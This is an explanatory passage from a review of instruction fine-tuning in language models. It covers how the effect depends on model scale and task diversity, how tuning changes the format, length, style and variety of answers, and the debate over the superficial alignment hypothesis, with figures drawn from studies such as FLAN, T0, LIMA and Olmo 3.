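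Some datasets overlapped almost completely with the model's pretraining data. In DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, only 61 of the 9,536 questions were clean, meaning free of this overlap. But the overlap was nearly always in the passage, which came from a public source, and the model had not read the question together with its answer. ReCoRD and PIQA, a dataset about everyday physical know-how, were more concerning because their scores were 2.7% and 1.7% lower on clean examples. Both ask for the best continuation of a text, so having read the full sentence before could help.

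Leaked text is also less of a threat to the before-and-after comparison than to FLAN's absolute scores, because LaMDA-PT had read the same pages.

Wei and colleagues list other limits. They tried only short instructions, and such a large model is expensive to run. FLAN also failed at some very simple requests. It could not return the second word of a sentence, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead.

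### Does it work only in very large models?

In the FLAN paper, Wei and colleagues also tested instruction fine-tuning on versions of LaMDA-PT with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. It improved the two largest models on new types of task but made the three smaller ones worse. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up all of a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

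The experiment included no models between 8 and 68 billion parameters. It also split the clusters into training and test sets in only one way, which the team acknowledged was not ideal.

Within weeks, results from T0, which has 11 billion parameters, contradicted this finding. T0 was a single model trained without four types of task: inference, resolving references, completing sentences, and telling apart the senses of a word. It beat its own base model on all 11 datasets tested and matched or beat every version of GPT-3 on nine of them. Compared with FLAN, it did better on CommitmentBank and RTE, about as well on StoryCloze, and worse on ANLI and Winogrande. A version with 3 billion parameters also improved on new tasks.

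The T0 team gave two possible reasons for the disagreement: their prompts were more varied, and their base model was different. T0 is based on T5, which has one part that processes the input and another that generates the output, and which was trained mainly to fill gaps in text. FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, has a single part that predicts each token from those before it.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) listed instruction following among the abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They put the threshold at 68 billion parameters, but mentioned T0 as an exception and warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed and that better training data, for example, could lower it.

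Later experiments make a general threshold very hard to defend. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on the original 2021 FLAN data. It scored 41.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, where guessing would give about 25%. So the original data could produce a capable small model. However, this was an easier test than leaving out a cluster, because the training data contained other question-answering datasets.

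The design of the base model doesn't explain the threshold either. He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Right Time Matters*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which predicts text from left to right, as LaMDA-PT does. After 160 examples, its scores for matching the reference answers on tasks outside the training set rose from about 15 to over 35. Much of that rapid gain probably came from learning how to lay out an answer. Even so, Llama-2-7B improved on these tasks, whereas the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA-PT got worse on tasks it hadn't been trained on.

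He and colleagues also found that loss on the new tasks could fall suddenly when the model reached training examples that resembled them, and that putting such examples early in the training made the improvement come sooner. They conclude that the effect is not truly zero-shot. This applies to FLAN as well, since removing a cluster takes away every dataset with a certain label but may leave similar examples under other labels.

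Much smaller models can learn to follow new instructions if the task is simple enough. In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained tiny six-layer networks to apply replacement rules to strings of letters. For example, applying the rule "iss → art" to "mississippi" gives "martissippi". Each model trained on a million examples, but the number of different rules varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new ones, however many examples of each rule they had, while those trained on more than 1,000 succeeded. This result doesn't transfer directly to ordinary language, but it shows a sharp threshold in how varied the training data must be, with model size held constant.

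A small model evidently has room for far more than 40 kinds of instruction, so the idea that a few dozen tasks fill it up also looks doubtful. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) turned web documents into about a billion pairs of instructions and answers, using millions of templates made from real users' queries. They then trained models from scratch on these pairs, in place of ordinary pretraining. A model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on the pairs scored 33.0% on MixEval, a mixture of knowledge and reasoning questions, while a model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens from the documents scored 24.0%. They did not keep any type of task out of training, so this is not evidence about new tasks.

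There may still be a lower limit for natural language. *CLASS-IT* (2025) describes instruction fine-tuning of very small models trained on a limited amount of text. The fine-tuning helped somewhat when the models had further training on particular tasks, but much less clearly in zero-shot tests. Those tests mostly covered grammar and facts, where following instructions is of little use.

Nobody seems to have established why the smaller LaMDA-PT models got worse. Google did not release them, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment with more varied data or a different split. The experiment shows only that this training mixture harmed those particular models. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, still states the finding more broadly, for models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and repeats the explanation about capacity.

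### More tasks, or more varied ones?

FLAN's scores were still rising when the team ran out of task clusters to add. Longpre and colleagues later combined the FLAN data with T0's and several other collections, for a total of 1,836 tasks, and trained T5 models of five sizes on subsets of them. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised MMLU scores by roughly the same number of points, and only the smallest model peaked before the full set. Scores on tasks that were in the training data instead peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell slightly, with smaller drops in the larger models.

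With the whole collection, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 50.3% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for the original FLAN data. The new collection had more tasks, but it also had prompts with and without examples, worked reasoning, and many reversed tasks. Without the reversed tasks, the score fell to 41.7%. On BIG-Bench Hard, the set of difficult reasoning tasks, the model scored slightly lower with the new collection than with the old one when the prompt had no examples (26.2 against 28.1), but much higher when it had examples (39.3 against 28.3).

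More tasks also don't guarantee better results. Super-Natural Instructions, one of the collections in the mixture, has about 1,600 tasks, while FLAN has 62 datasets. Yet the same T5 model scored 35.6% on MMLU after training on Super-Natural Instructions alone, almost 6 points less than with the FLAN data. Removing it from an evenly weighted mixture lowered the score by half a point. Longpre and colleagues warn against expecting further gains from more tasks without attention to their quality and variety.

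Newer work has found similar results. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained only on narrow families of replacement rules, such as rules about long runs of repeated letters, failed on less restricted rules. In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) built 36 training sets of 20,000 instructions each. The sets differed in how many areas they covered and in how much a model could learn from each example. These two properties explained over 70% of the variation in the trained models' loss. But the test instructions came from the same pool as the training data, so the result is more about learning in general than about performance on new types of task.

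*DIVE* (2026) tested new conditions more directly, in models that learn to use software tools. Increasing the number of training examples from 12,000 to 48,000 without changing the kind of task or the tools mainly improved performance on familiar tasks. Adding more varied tasks and tools gave larger and steadier gains on unfamiliar tests.

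## How does it change the form of a model's answers?

A base model's reply to a request can fail because of its form alone. The model may continue the request instead of answering it, use a word that the scoring program doesn't accept, or give the right answer and then keep writing. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model on thousands of examples in which the answer comes straight after the request, has the usual wording and length for its task, and then ends.

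The model learns when to stop the same way it learns which words to write. Developers usually put an end marker after the target answer and count it in the loss. If the answer is "no" and the untuned model gives the end marker a probability of 0.05 after that word, that position adds −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. Training reduces this loss by making the model more likely to stop there.

### Staying within the allowed answers

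Classification tasks accept only a few answers. Researchers often score base models on these tasks by rank classification, which takes the allowed answer with the highest probability as the model's answer. Wei and colleagues consider this method logically sound but imperfect, because a model may divide its probability among several ways of saying the same thing.

Suppose a prompt asks whether a shop opens on Sundays, and the model gives these probabilities for its reply.

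| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| yes | 0.20 |
| yeah | 0.15 |
| correct | 0.15 |
| no | 0.30 |
| anything else | 0.20 |

Rank classification compares only the probabilities of "yes" (0.20) and "no" (0.30), so it picks "no", even though the three affirmative replies have a combined probability of 0.50.

To avoid this, the FLAN team added a suffix to classification prompts, made up of the token OPTIONS and a list of the allowed answers. The target in training is always on the list, so the model learns to put its probability on the listed answers. If the 0.30 on "yeah" and "correct" moved to "yes", then "yes" would beat "no" by 0.50 to 0.30. With the list, the model also doesn't have to guess whether a dataset uses "yes", "true" or some other label.

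### How much of the gain is only format?

A model that has learned to pick from a list will score better than one that hasn't, even if it picks at random. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, measured how much of the gain from instruction fine-tuning this could explain. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on 756 English tasks from Super-Natural Instructions and tested it on 119 others. Each task has a written definition and some examples.

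They first reduced the task definitions to the allowed answers. One task presents a short story with two possible middle sentences and asks which one makes the story incoherent. Its simplified definition is "Label: 1. Label: 2." For most tasks with free-text answers, such as writing a question about a paragraph, they deleted the definition. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well as models that had the full definitions, whether they trained on 10 examples per task or 800.

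Next, Kung and Peng kept the definitions but replaced the solved example in each training prompt with one in the right format but with a wrong answer. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task, though with 200 the models trained on correct examples did slightly better. Wrong examples in the test prompts lowered the scores, mostly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle". The models could evidently pick up a pattern from an example at test time, even if correct examples had added little during training.

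The comparison with guessing is the most striking result.

| Method | Valid labels | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned T5 | 27% | 12.78% |
| T5 after one training example per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random guessing among valid labels | 100% | 42.6% |

One example per task more than tripled the score, but the model still did no better than guessing. It could have made this entire gain by learning which answers were allowed. With 200 examples per task, the score reached 52%, about 9 points above guessing, so the model had learned something more.

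Format errors can also hide a model's ability. T0 scored 34.03% on these classification tasks, which is worse than guessing, because only about 65% of its answers were valid labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to valid labels, its score rose to 51.31% with no change to its weights. The same restriction raised the score of a T5 model trained on 10 examples per task from 44.29% to only 47.12%, because 96% of its answers were already valid labels. T0 was therefore the better classifier, although it had scored 10 points lower without the restriction.

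Kung and Peng acknowledge that they tested no model above 7 billion parameters and worked mainly with one collection of tasks, though they repeated the simplified-definition test on T0's training data and got a similar result (60.69, against 61.93 for the original prompts). They also say a pretrained model may already understand instructions to some extent, which they did not study.

The design has another weakness. The prompts with simplified definitions still contained two correctly solved examples, from which a model can often work out the task, and the prompts with wrong examples still contained the definition. The experiments show that a model can do without much of one source of information if it has the other, which is a weaker finding than that it ignores instructions.

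FLAN's standard prompts had no solved examples, so the instruction was the only description of the task. This probably explains much of the apparent conflict with the FLAN ablation, in which training without instructions lowered the average score by about 18 points. Learning the allowed answers can't account for all of that loss, because scores also fell by half on translation, which has no list of labels.

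Kung and Peng's results for Alpaca also suggest that models can learn to use the wording of task definitions. This 7-billion-parameter model was trained on varied requests but not further tuned on Super-Natural Instructions. Simplifying the definitions in the test prompts lowered its classification score by only 3.4 points (from 45.08 to 41.66). On free-text tasks, its score for overlap with the reference answers fell by almost 10 points (from 44.40 to 34.80). The definition evidently mattered more when the model had to write more than a label.

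### Training on damaged instructions

If a model mostly learns how to answer, it should tolerate badly written instructions in its training data. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tested this on four base models from the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used only supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment isolates that stage. They took about 123,000 examples and damaged the instructions in six ways, such as misspelling, deleting or shuffling a quarter of the words, but left the inputs and answers intact.

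Damaging the instructions did little harm to the models' test scores. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.1% on the multiple-choice test MMLU after training on clean instructions and 78.6% after training only on damaged ones. Differences for the other models were mostly small too. But fine-tuning itself often made little difference to these scores. The smallest Qwen model scored 74.3% on MMLU both before and after tuning. The test prompts included solved examples, which already show a base model how to answer.

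TruthfulQA is a better test because fine-tuning had a large effect on its scores. Its questions invite common misconceptions, and Alajrami and colleagues measured the share of answers that were both true and informative. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that share rose from 33.5% to 60.2% after training on a version of Alpaca with clean instructions. It rose to 61.3% when they trained the model with the words of every instruction in random order, so the gain did not depend on coherent instructions.

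A shuffled instruction still contains all its words, though, so "paragraph shorter the rewrite" is fairly easy to understand. Losing an important word may do more damage. When Alajrami and colleagues changed "correct" to "following" in a test question about the correct order of adjectives, the 70-billion-parameter model answered incorrectly. It answered a similar question correctly when the instruction contained only misspellings. These are single examples, but they fit the idea that a model needs an instruction's key words more than its grammar.

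### Formats that the user asks for

Assistants also have to follow requirements that vary between requests, such as a minimum length or a certain number of sections. IFEval tests this with 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, ran it on versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 saved after each stage of training.

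| Stage of Olmo 3 Instruct | Prompts with all requirements met |
|---|---|
| Base model | 44.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 78.7% |
| After preference training | 78.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 82.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced 34 of the 37 points gained. Those 34 points came from two rounds of it, because the Instruct model started from the reasoning model's supervised version, which scored 78.0%. The training data also overlapped with the IFEval prompts, which may have raised the scores. The base model met the requirements at least once in sixteen attempts on 74.1% of the prompts. Some of those successes must be luck, but much of the gain from fine-tuning here comes from more reliably meeting requirements that the base model could already meet sometimes.

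Lists improve less evenly. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked models 9,045 factual questions whose answers are lists of 3 to 10 items. Some questions need a flat list, and others need details under each item. The table gives the percentage of answers in each category for base models and their released instruct versions.

| Model | No format error | Flat and nested items mixed | Too few items |
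|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 43.6 | 15.6 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruct | 53.9 | 0.7 | 29.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, base | 37.7 | 34.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, instruct | 55.4 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, base | 42.5 | 18.6 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, instruct | 49.8 | 3.5 | 20.2 |

The instruct models were more consistent than the base models but more often gave fewer than three items. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran suggest that tuning may make models more cautious. On their overall format score, the instruct version of the larger Qwen model scored 51.7 and its base version 52.0, but the instruct version reached 90.1 when it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

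The comparison uses released instruct models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also gave the base models five solved examples in the prompt, because base models need examples to produce lists reliably, but gave the instruct models none. The table therefore understates how much better the instruct models are at responding to a plain request.

### Length

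Supervised fine-tuning makes a model's answers about as long as those in its training data. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) shows this for Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems. The training answers averaged 457 characters, and the model's answers to 50 test problems had the following average lengths.

| Training | Average answer length in characters |
|---|---|
| None | 289 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 426 |
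| The same, then preference training on 9,000 examples | 446 |
| Preference training alone on 10,000 examples | 568 |

Supervised fine-tuning on a thousand examples brought the length of the model's answers most of the way from that of the base model to that of the training data. Preference training without a supervised stage made answers longer than those in the training data, and many rambled through several steps. When preference training followed the supervised stage, it had little further effect on length.

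A model can also learn to write answers of a requested length. In *Controlled Diversity* (2025), answers deviated from the requested length by an average of 108% before supervised fine-tuning on prompts with length requirements, and by 7.61% after one pass through the data. Nine more passes reduced the deviation only to 5.35%. The models could not meet word-count requirements, which were new to them, so they had learned to meet only the kinds of length requirement in their training data.

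Preference training also contributes to the long answers of many assistants. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares models with and without preference fine-tuning. The models with it gave first replies that were 71 characters longer on average, and people tended to prefer longer replies. The Olmo 3 team also found a bias towards length in its unfiltered preference data. When the team controlled for length during preference training, the model's answers became much shorter. Its benchmark scores fell at first, but it ended up ahead after reinforcement learning.

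Length can also distort measurements of style. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, studied whether models repeat the other speaker's grammar. For example, someone who has just heard "I gave you the book" is more likely to say "you sent your mother the letter" than "you sent the letter to your mother". Eberstadt took 707 everyday conversations in which a model had replaced one of the speakers, parsed each reply, and counted the grammatical patterns it shared with the previous turn.

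In all eight pairs of Llama and Gemma models, the instruct version repeated more grammatical patterns from the previous turn than the base version, and the odds that a pattern reappeared were 1.56 times as high. But the instruct models' replies also contained more grammatical structure, which gives any pattern more chances to appear, and they overlapped more with unrelated sentences too. When Eberstadt held the number of different patterns in the reply constant, the odds were only 0.60 times those for the base models, so the higher overall repetition doesn't show a stronger tendency to copy. Because these were released models, the difference could come from any part of post-training.

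### House style

Instruct models seem to write less like humans than base models do. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) compared the grammar of model and human writing. Instruct models used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at 2 to 5 times the human rate, and nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. In Llama 3, where the researchers could compare both versions, the instruct models' grammar was further from human writing than the base models' grammar.

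*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports a similar pattern. It placed texts on six scales of style, and those from the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human texts overall. Texts from davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, also came close. The paper attributes this to davinci-002 having had neither instruction fine-tuning nor preference training, and to its pretraining data containing no text from earlier language models. Some texts from an instruct version of GPT-3.5 had nearly identical positions to one another on two of the scales.

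None of these comparisons separates the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training. *Not X, but When* (2026) does so for one habit in Mandarin, the construction "not X, but Y". Commercial models used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters in their answers to 1,061 prompts, compared with 0.942 times in human writing. The paper also tested twelve open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including base models, versions after supervised fine-tuning and versions after preference training. Ten of the twelve used the construction less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, and the highest rate was 1.41.

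So neither stage of training necessarily produces this habit. The commercial models may have acquired it from their particular training data, a later stage or something else in their development. Supervised fine-tuning may not be the cause of every recognisable habit of an assistant.

### Variety

A base model asked for a story sixteen times will write a wider range of stories than an instruct model. Earlier studies disagreed about whether preference training or supervised fine-tuning causes this loss of variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared three lines of Olmo 3 models across 15 tasks to find out at which stage the variety disappears.

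They generated K = 16 answers to each prompt and converted each answer into a vector e, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The variety score is

D = 1 − [2 / K(K − 1)] Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ),

where the sum covers every pair of answers and the cosine measures how similar two vectors are. A score of 0 means that all the answers have practically the same meaning. The average fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.11 for the finished Instruct model and 0.12 for Think, the version that writes out its reasoning. The researchers removed the reasoning before scoring. The table shows how each stage changed the score, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

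| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of variety in both lines. This fits how it works, since each training example makes one answer more likely and all others less likely. A third line, RL-Zero, had neither supervised fine-tuning nor preference training and kept 93% of the variety. But its models solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

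How much variety a model loses seems to depend on the answers it is trained on. Two related models wrote the answers for Think, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. Instruct started from Think's supervised version, which had already lost most of its variety, and training on the broader data restored a median of 40% of the loss. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore increase variety as well as reduce it. Because Think and Instruct differ in their starting points as well as their data, Karouzos and colleagues describe the link between data and variety as an association.

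On a test of story writing, Think's score for varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By another measure, sixteen stories from the base model amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones. That number fell to 3.2 for the Instruct model after supervised fine-tuning, and to 2.6 after all its training. The stories did improve, however, with a model acting as judge preferring those from the supervised stage to the base model's in 93% of comparisons.

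Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, so not all of the loss is harmful. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but 83% remained on IFEval, where many different texts can meet the same requirements.

This loss of variety is harder to justify for questions on which people reasonably disagree. On prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and contested topics, the score fell from 0.408 to 0.141 after the Instruct model's supervised fine-tuning, a drop of about two-thirds before preference training began. By the end of training it was 0.090. The score measures only how much the answers differ, not which points of view became rarer.

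## Does it teach new abilities or bring out existing ones?

Some researchers think instruction fine-tuning changes little besides the form of a model's answers. On this view, a base model already has the knowledge and skills to answer most requests, and fine-tuning only makes it use them.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means any training that turns a base model into an assistant. According to the hypothesis, a model gets almost all of its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can already imitate the sales pages, quarrels, exam papers and helpful answers found in web text. It only has to learn to stick to helpful answers, so a small set of examples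 should be enough.

To test this, the team made LIMA by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on just 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, without any preference training. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant. Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, on 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

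When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples, its helpfulness scores stayed level. But adding 30 sample conversations to LIMA's original 1,000 training examples raised the share of its conversational replies that the team graded excellent from 45.2% to 76.1%. The model had probably learned most of what it needed to hold a conversation during pretraining, since 30 examples seem too few to teach it.

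The main weakness of this evidence is that it relies on which answers people (or a model acting as judge) prefer. Requests for advice, recipes and stories rarely test whether a model can work through a hard problem, and a fluent answer can win despite mistakes.

### Comparing word choices before and after

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in individual tokens. They had a tuned model write an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, then checked where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions.

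Llama-2-7B and its chat version had the same first-choice token at 77.7% of positions, averaged over 1,000 requests. At 92.2% of positions, the chat version's token was among the base model's top three. The tokens that shifted most mostly concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and "cannot", while names and facts mostly stayed the same. The differences were largest at the start of an answer. Llama-2's chat version has also had preference training, but the share of strongly shifted tokens was similarly small, 5% to 7%, in two pairs where the tuned model had only had supervised fine-tuning.

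This suggests that the base model can supply most of the content once an answer has begun in the right way. However, the base model gets a lot of help in this method, because it always continues text that the tuned model has written. A 100-token answer would still contain about 22 tokens that the base model would not have ranked first, and a few of those can determine what the rest of the answer says. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to chess. A weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

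Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same behaviour without changing any weights. Their method, URIAL, puts a prompt of about 1,000 tokens in front of every request, containing a description of a helpful assistant and three carefully styled examples. GPT models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, while its official instruct version averaged 4.44. The prompt raised Llama-2-7B's average from 2.90 to 4.33, slightly below the 4.46 of a version with supervised fine-tuning.

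A prompt cannot add much knowledge, so the base models must already have had most of what these answers required, just as LaMDA-PT could already translate when given five examples. But the open models remained weak at mathematics and programming, with or without tuning, and Lin and colleagues say these tasks may still require changing the weights.

### Following instructions without training on them

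Hewitt and colleagues removed parts of instruction fine-tuning that seem essential and checked whether models still followed instructions. They used two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, and fine-tuned a copy of each in the normal way on the LIMA data for comparison. AlpacaEval's automatic judge then compared each altered model's answers with those of the normally tuned copy, correcting for length. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

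| What the base model received | Llama-2-7B, win rate | OLMo-7B, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 1,030 LIMA answers without their instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three handwritten rules and no training | 24.4% | – |

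In the second row, the team replaced every instruction with an empty string, so training minimised −log p(answer) instead of −log p(answer | instruction). This goes further than the scrambled instructions of Alajrami and colleagues or the simplified prompts of Kung and Peng, because no description of the task remained. The models could not have learned from this data which answer belongs to which request, yet they performed fairly close to normally fine-tuned models. Just under 10% of the LIMA answers begin by rephrasing the question, which might have revealed the instruction, but removing most of the rephrasing left OLMo's result almost unchanged.

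If a base model can already match answers to requests, why does it so rarely answer? Hewitt and colleagues tested one explanation by checking how often

p(right answer | instruction) > p(answer to another instruction | instruction).

This held for 80.4% of pairs in the Llama-2-7B base model and 77.4% in the tuned version. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Fine-tuning therefore did not improve the matching at all. (Chance would be 50%. The comparison uses the probability of the whole answer, so a short wrong answer can beat a long right one, which may explain why neither model scored higher.)

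Suppose that after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", a base model gives a tiramisu recipe a probability of one in a billion, advice about visas one in a trillion, and another request, "Give me a recipe for cake", one in a thousand. The recipe is more likely than the visa advice, but the other request is far more likely than either. Training on answers alone, without the requests, makes all answers more likely and further requests less likely. The tiramisu recipe can then become the most likely output, even though the model has learned nothing new about how recipes relate to requests for them.

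The results for narrow training data suggest that a model doesn't need to be shown what good answers to general requests look like. The model trained only on poems wrote ordinary prose when asked how US states got their names, and the one trained on recipes wrote a list of states, starting with a hyphen as its recipes had. The model trained on mathematics kept the notation of its training data for similar problems, but on most other requests the only trace of that data was that its answers tended to end with four hash signs and a number.

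The models fine-tuned on chess games were the exception. They answered almost everything with a chess game, perhaps because chess games begin with one of very few moves, which a model can easily learn to produce whatever the prompt. So not every kind of fine-tuning leads to instruction following.

Finally, the team wrote three rules by hand and applied them to Llama-2-7B without changing its weights. The first makes the end marker steadily more likely as the answer grows. The second raises or lowers the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for example making "I" and "should" less likely because the base model used them to begin needless refusals. The third penalises any token that the answer already contains. At each position, the combined probability of a token w after the text x is

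p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules contain no information about recipes, history or what a request means, but the win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. Without the end-marker rule, it was only 10.4%. A large and complicated change to the model is therefore not necessary for basic instruction following.

A win rate of 24.4% still means the judge preferred the normally tuned model about three times out of four, and some of the rule-based answers were coherent but not very good. The experiments show that a base model needs little change to answer at all, but fine-tuning may also improve the quality of its answers.

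### Had the base models already trained on instructions?

These results would be less surprising if the base models had already been trained on instructions with answers, as Olmo 3's base model had. Fine-tuning would then bring out an ability the models had learned from similar training earlier. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama-2. They also tested OLMo-7B, because its developers had not intentionally put any instruction data in its pretraining text, and the results were similar.

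OLMo's web text must still have contained plenty of questions followed by answers, so even without instruction tuning, the model would have been trained on examples of people answering requests. This fits the hypothesis, which is about what models learn from pretraining.

### Abilities that keep improving with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with checkable answers to test the claim that a few examples are enough. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to about 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or multi-step reasoning. Scores kept rising as examples were added, roughly following a power law P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is the score, D the number of examples and b a constant for each model and task.

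They also used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type. On mathematics and multi-step questions, most of the improvement in formatting came from the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall as the training set grew. This is consistent with the hypothesis being right about format but wrong about the rest.

Their strongest result against the LIMA evidence comes from comparing two copies of Llama-3-8B, one trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On new problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But GPT-4o, using LIMA's own judging prompt, preferred the LIMA copy's answers on 84.4% of problems and the mathematics copy's on only 0.24%. Because this method so strongly favours the copy that is worse at mathematics, it cannot show whether 1,000 general examples are enough to bring out a model's abilities.

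The rising scores do not prove that fine-tuning created a new ability. The base model might already have been able to solve a problem occasionally, and more examples might have made it succeed more often. The study shows that scores keep improving beyond 1,000 examples, which refutes a strong version of the hypothesis but not the claim that the model's abilities come mostly from pretraining.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate changes of style from deeper ones. A language model turns the text so far into a vector h, and its final layer W turns h into a score for every token, Wh. The researchers kept the rest of the base model fixed and retrained only W to match the tuned model's probabilities as closely as possible. Retraining W can make certain words more or less likely in a given context, but it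 cannot change how the model combines information from different parts of the text. They therefore count whatever it reproduces of the tuned model's behavior as superficial.

| Model | School mathematics, correct | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 3.7% | 34% |
| Base with new final layer | 14.0% | 66% |
| Chat version | 23.0% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B, base | 6.6% | 23% |
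| Base with new final layer | 22.6% | 55% |
| Chat version | 32.4% | 71% |

The new final layer also removed all the harmful answers in a safety test, as the full tuning did. In mathematics, it recovered only 58% of the gain on average. In a problem about the total price of some pastries, the model with the new final layer set out the steps properly and calculated the three parts as $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894. The chat version gave the correct total, $694.

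The gap suggests that tuning changed more than the style of the solutions, though some of the gap may come from the chat models' preference training. The definition of "superficial" is also debatable, since some style changes might require adjustments earlier in the network.

### How much information does fine-tuning have to add?

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the hypothesis, which does not define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these terms with a quantity measured in bits. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ is the length of the shortest computer program P that reaches the target:

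C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P on T) ≥ δ }.

A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to process English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. A program that can use a pretrained model with weights θ may be much shorter. Its minimum length is C(T, δ | θ), and the difference between this and the minimum length without the model is the information the model contains about the task. The hypothesis is that, for many complex tasks, a short program can reach a high score with the help of a pretrained model.

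Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the team built programs and used their lengths as an upper limit. Each contained a compressed prompt, compressed fine-tuning examples, or a small set of additional weights. This puts prompting and fine-tuning on the same scale. The lengths exclude the base model and standard software libraries.

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model solved 72.2% of school mathematics problems with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. Without such a program, the base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score on English-to-French translation from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU. Programs of about 500 bytes are too small to teach arithmetic or French, so these abilities must have come from the base models. For most of these tests, the team used versions saved before the later stages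 of pretraining, which avoids the instruction data added at the end of Olmo 3's pretraining.

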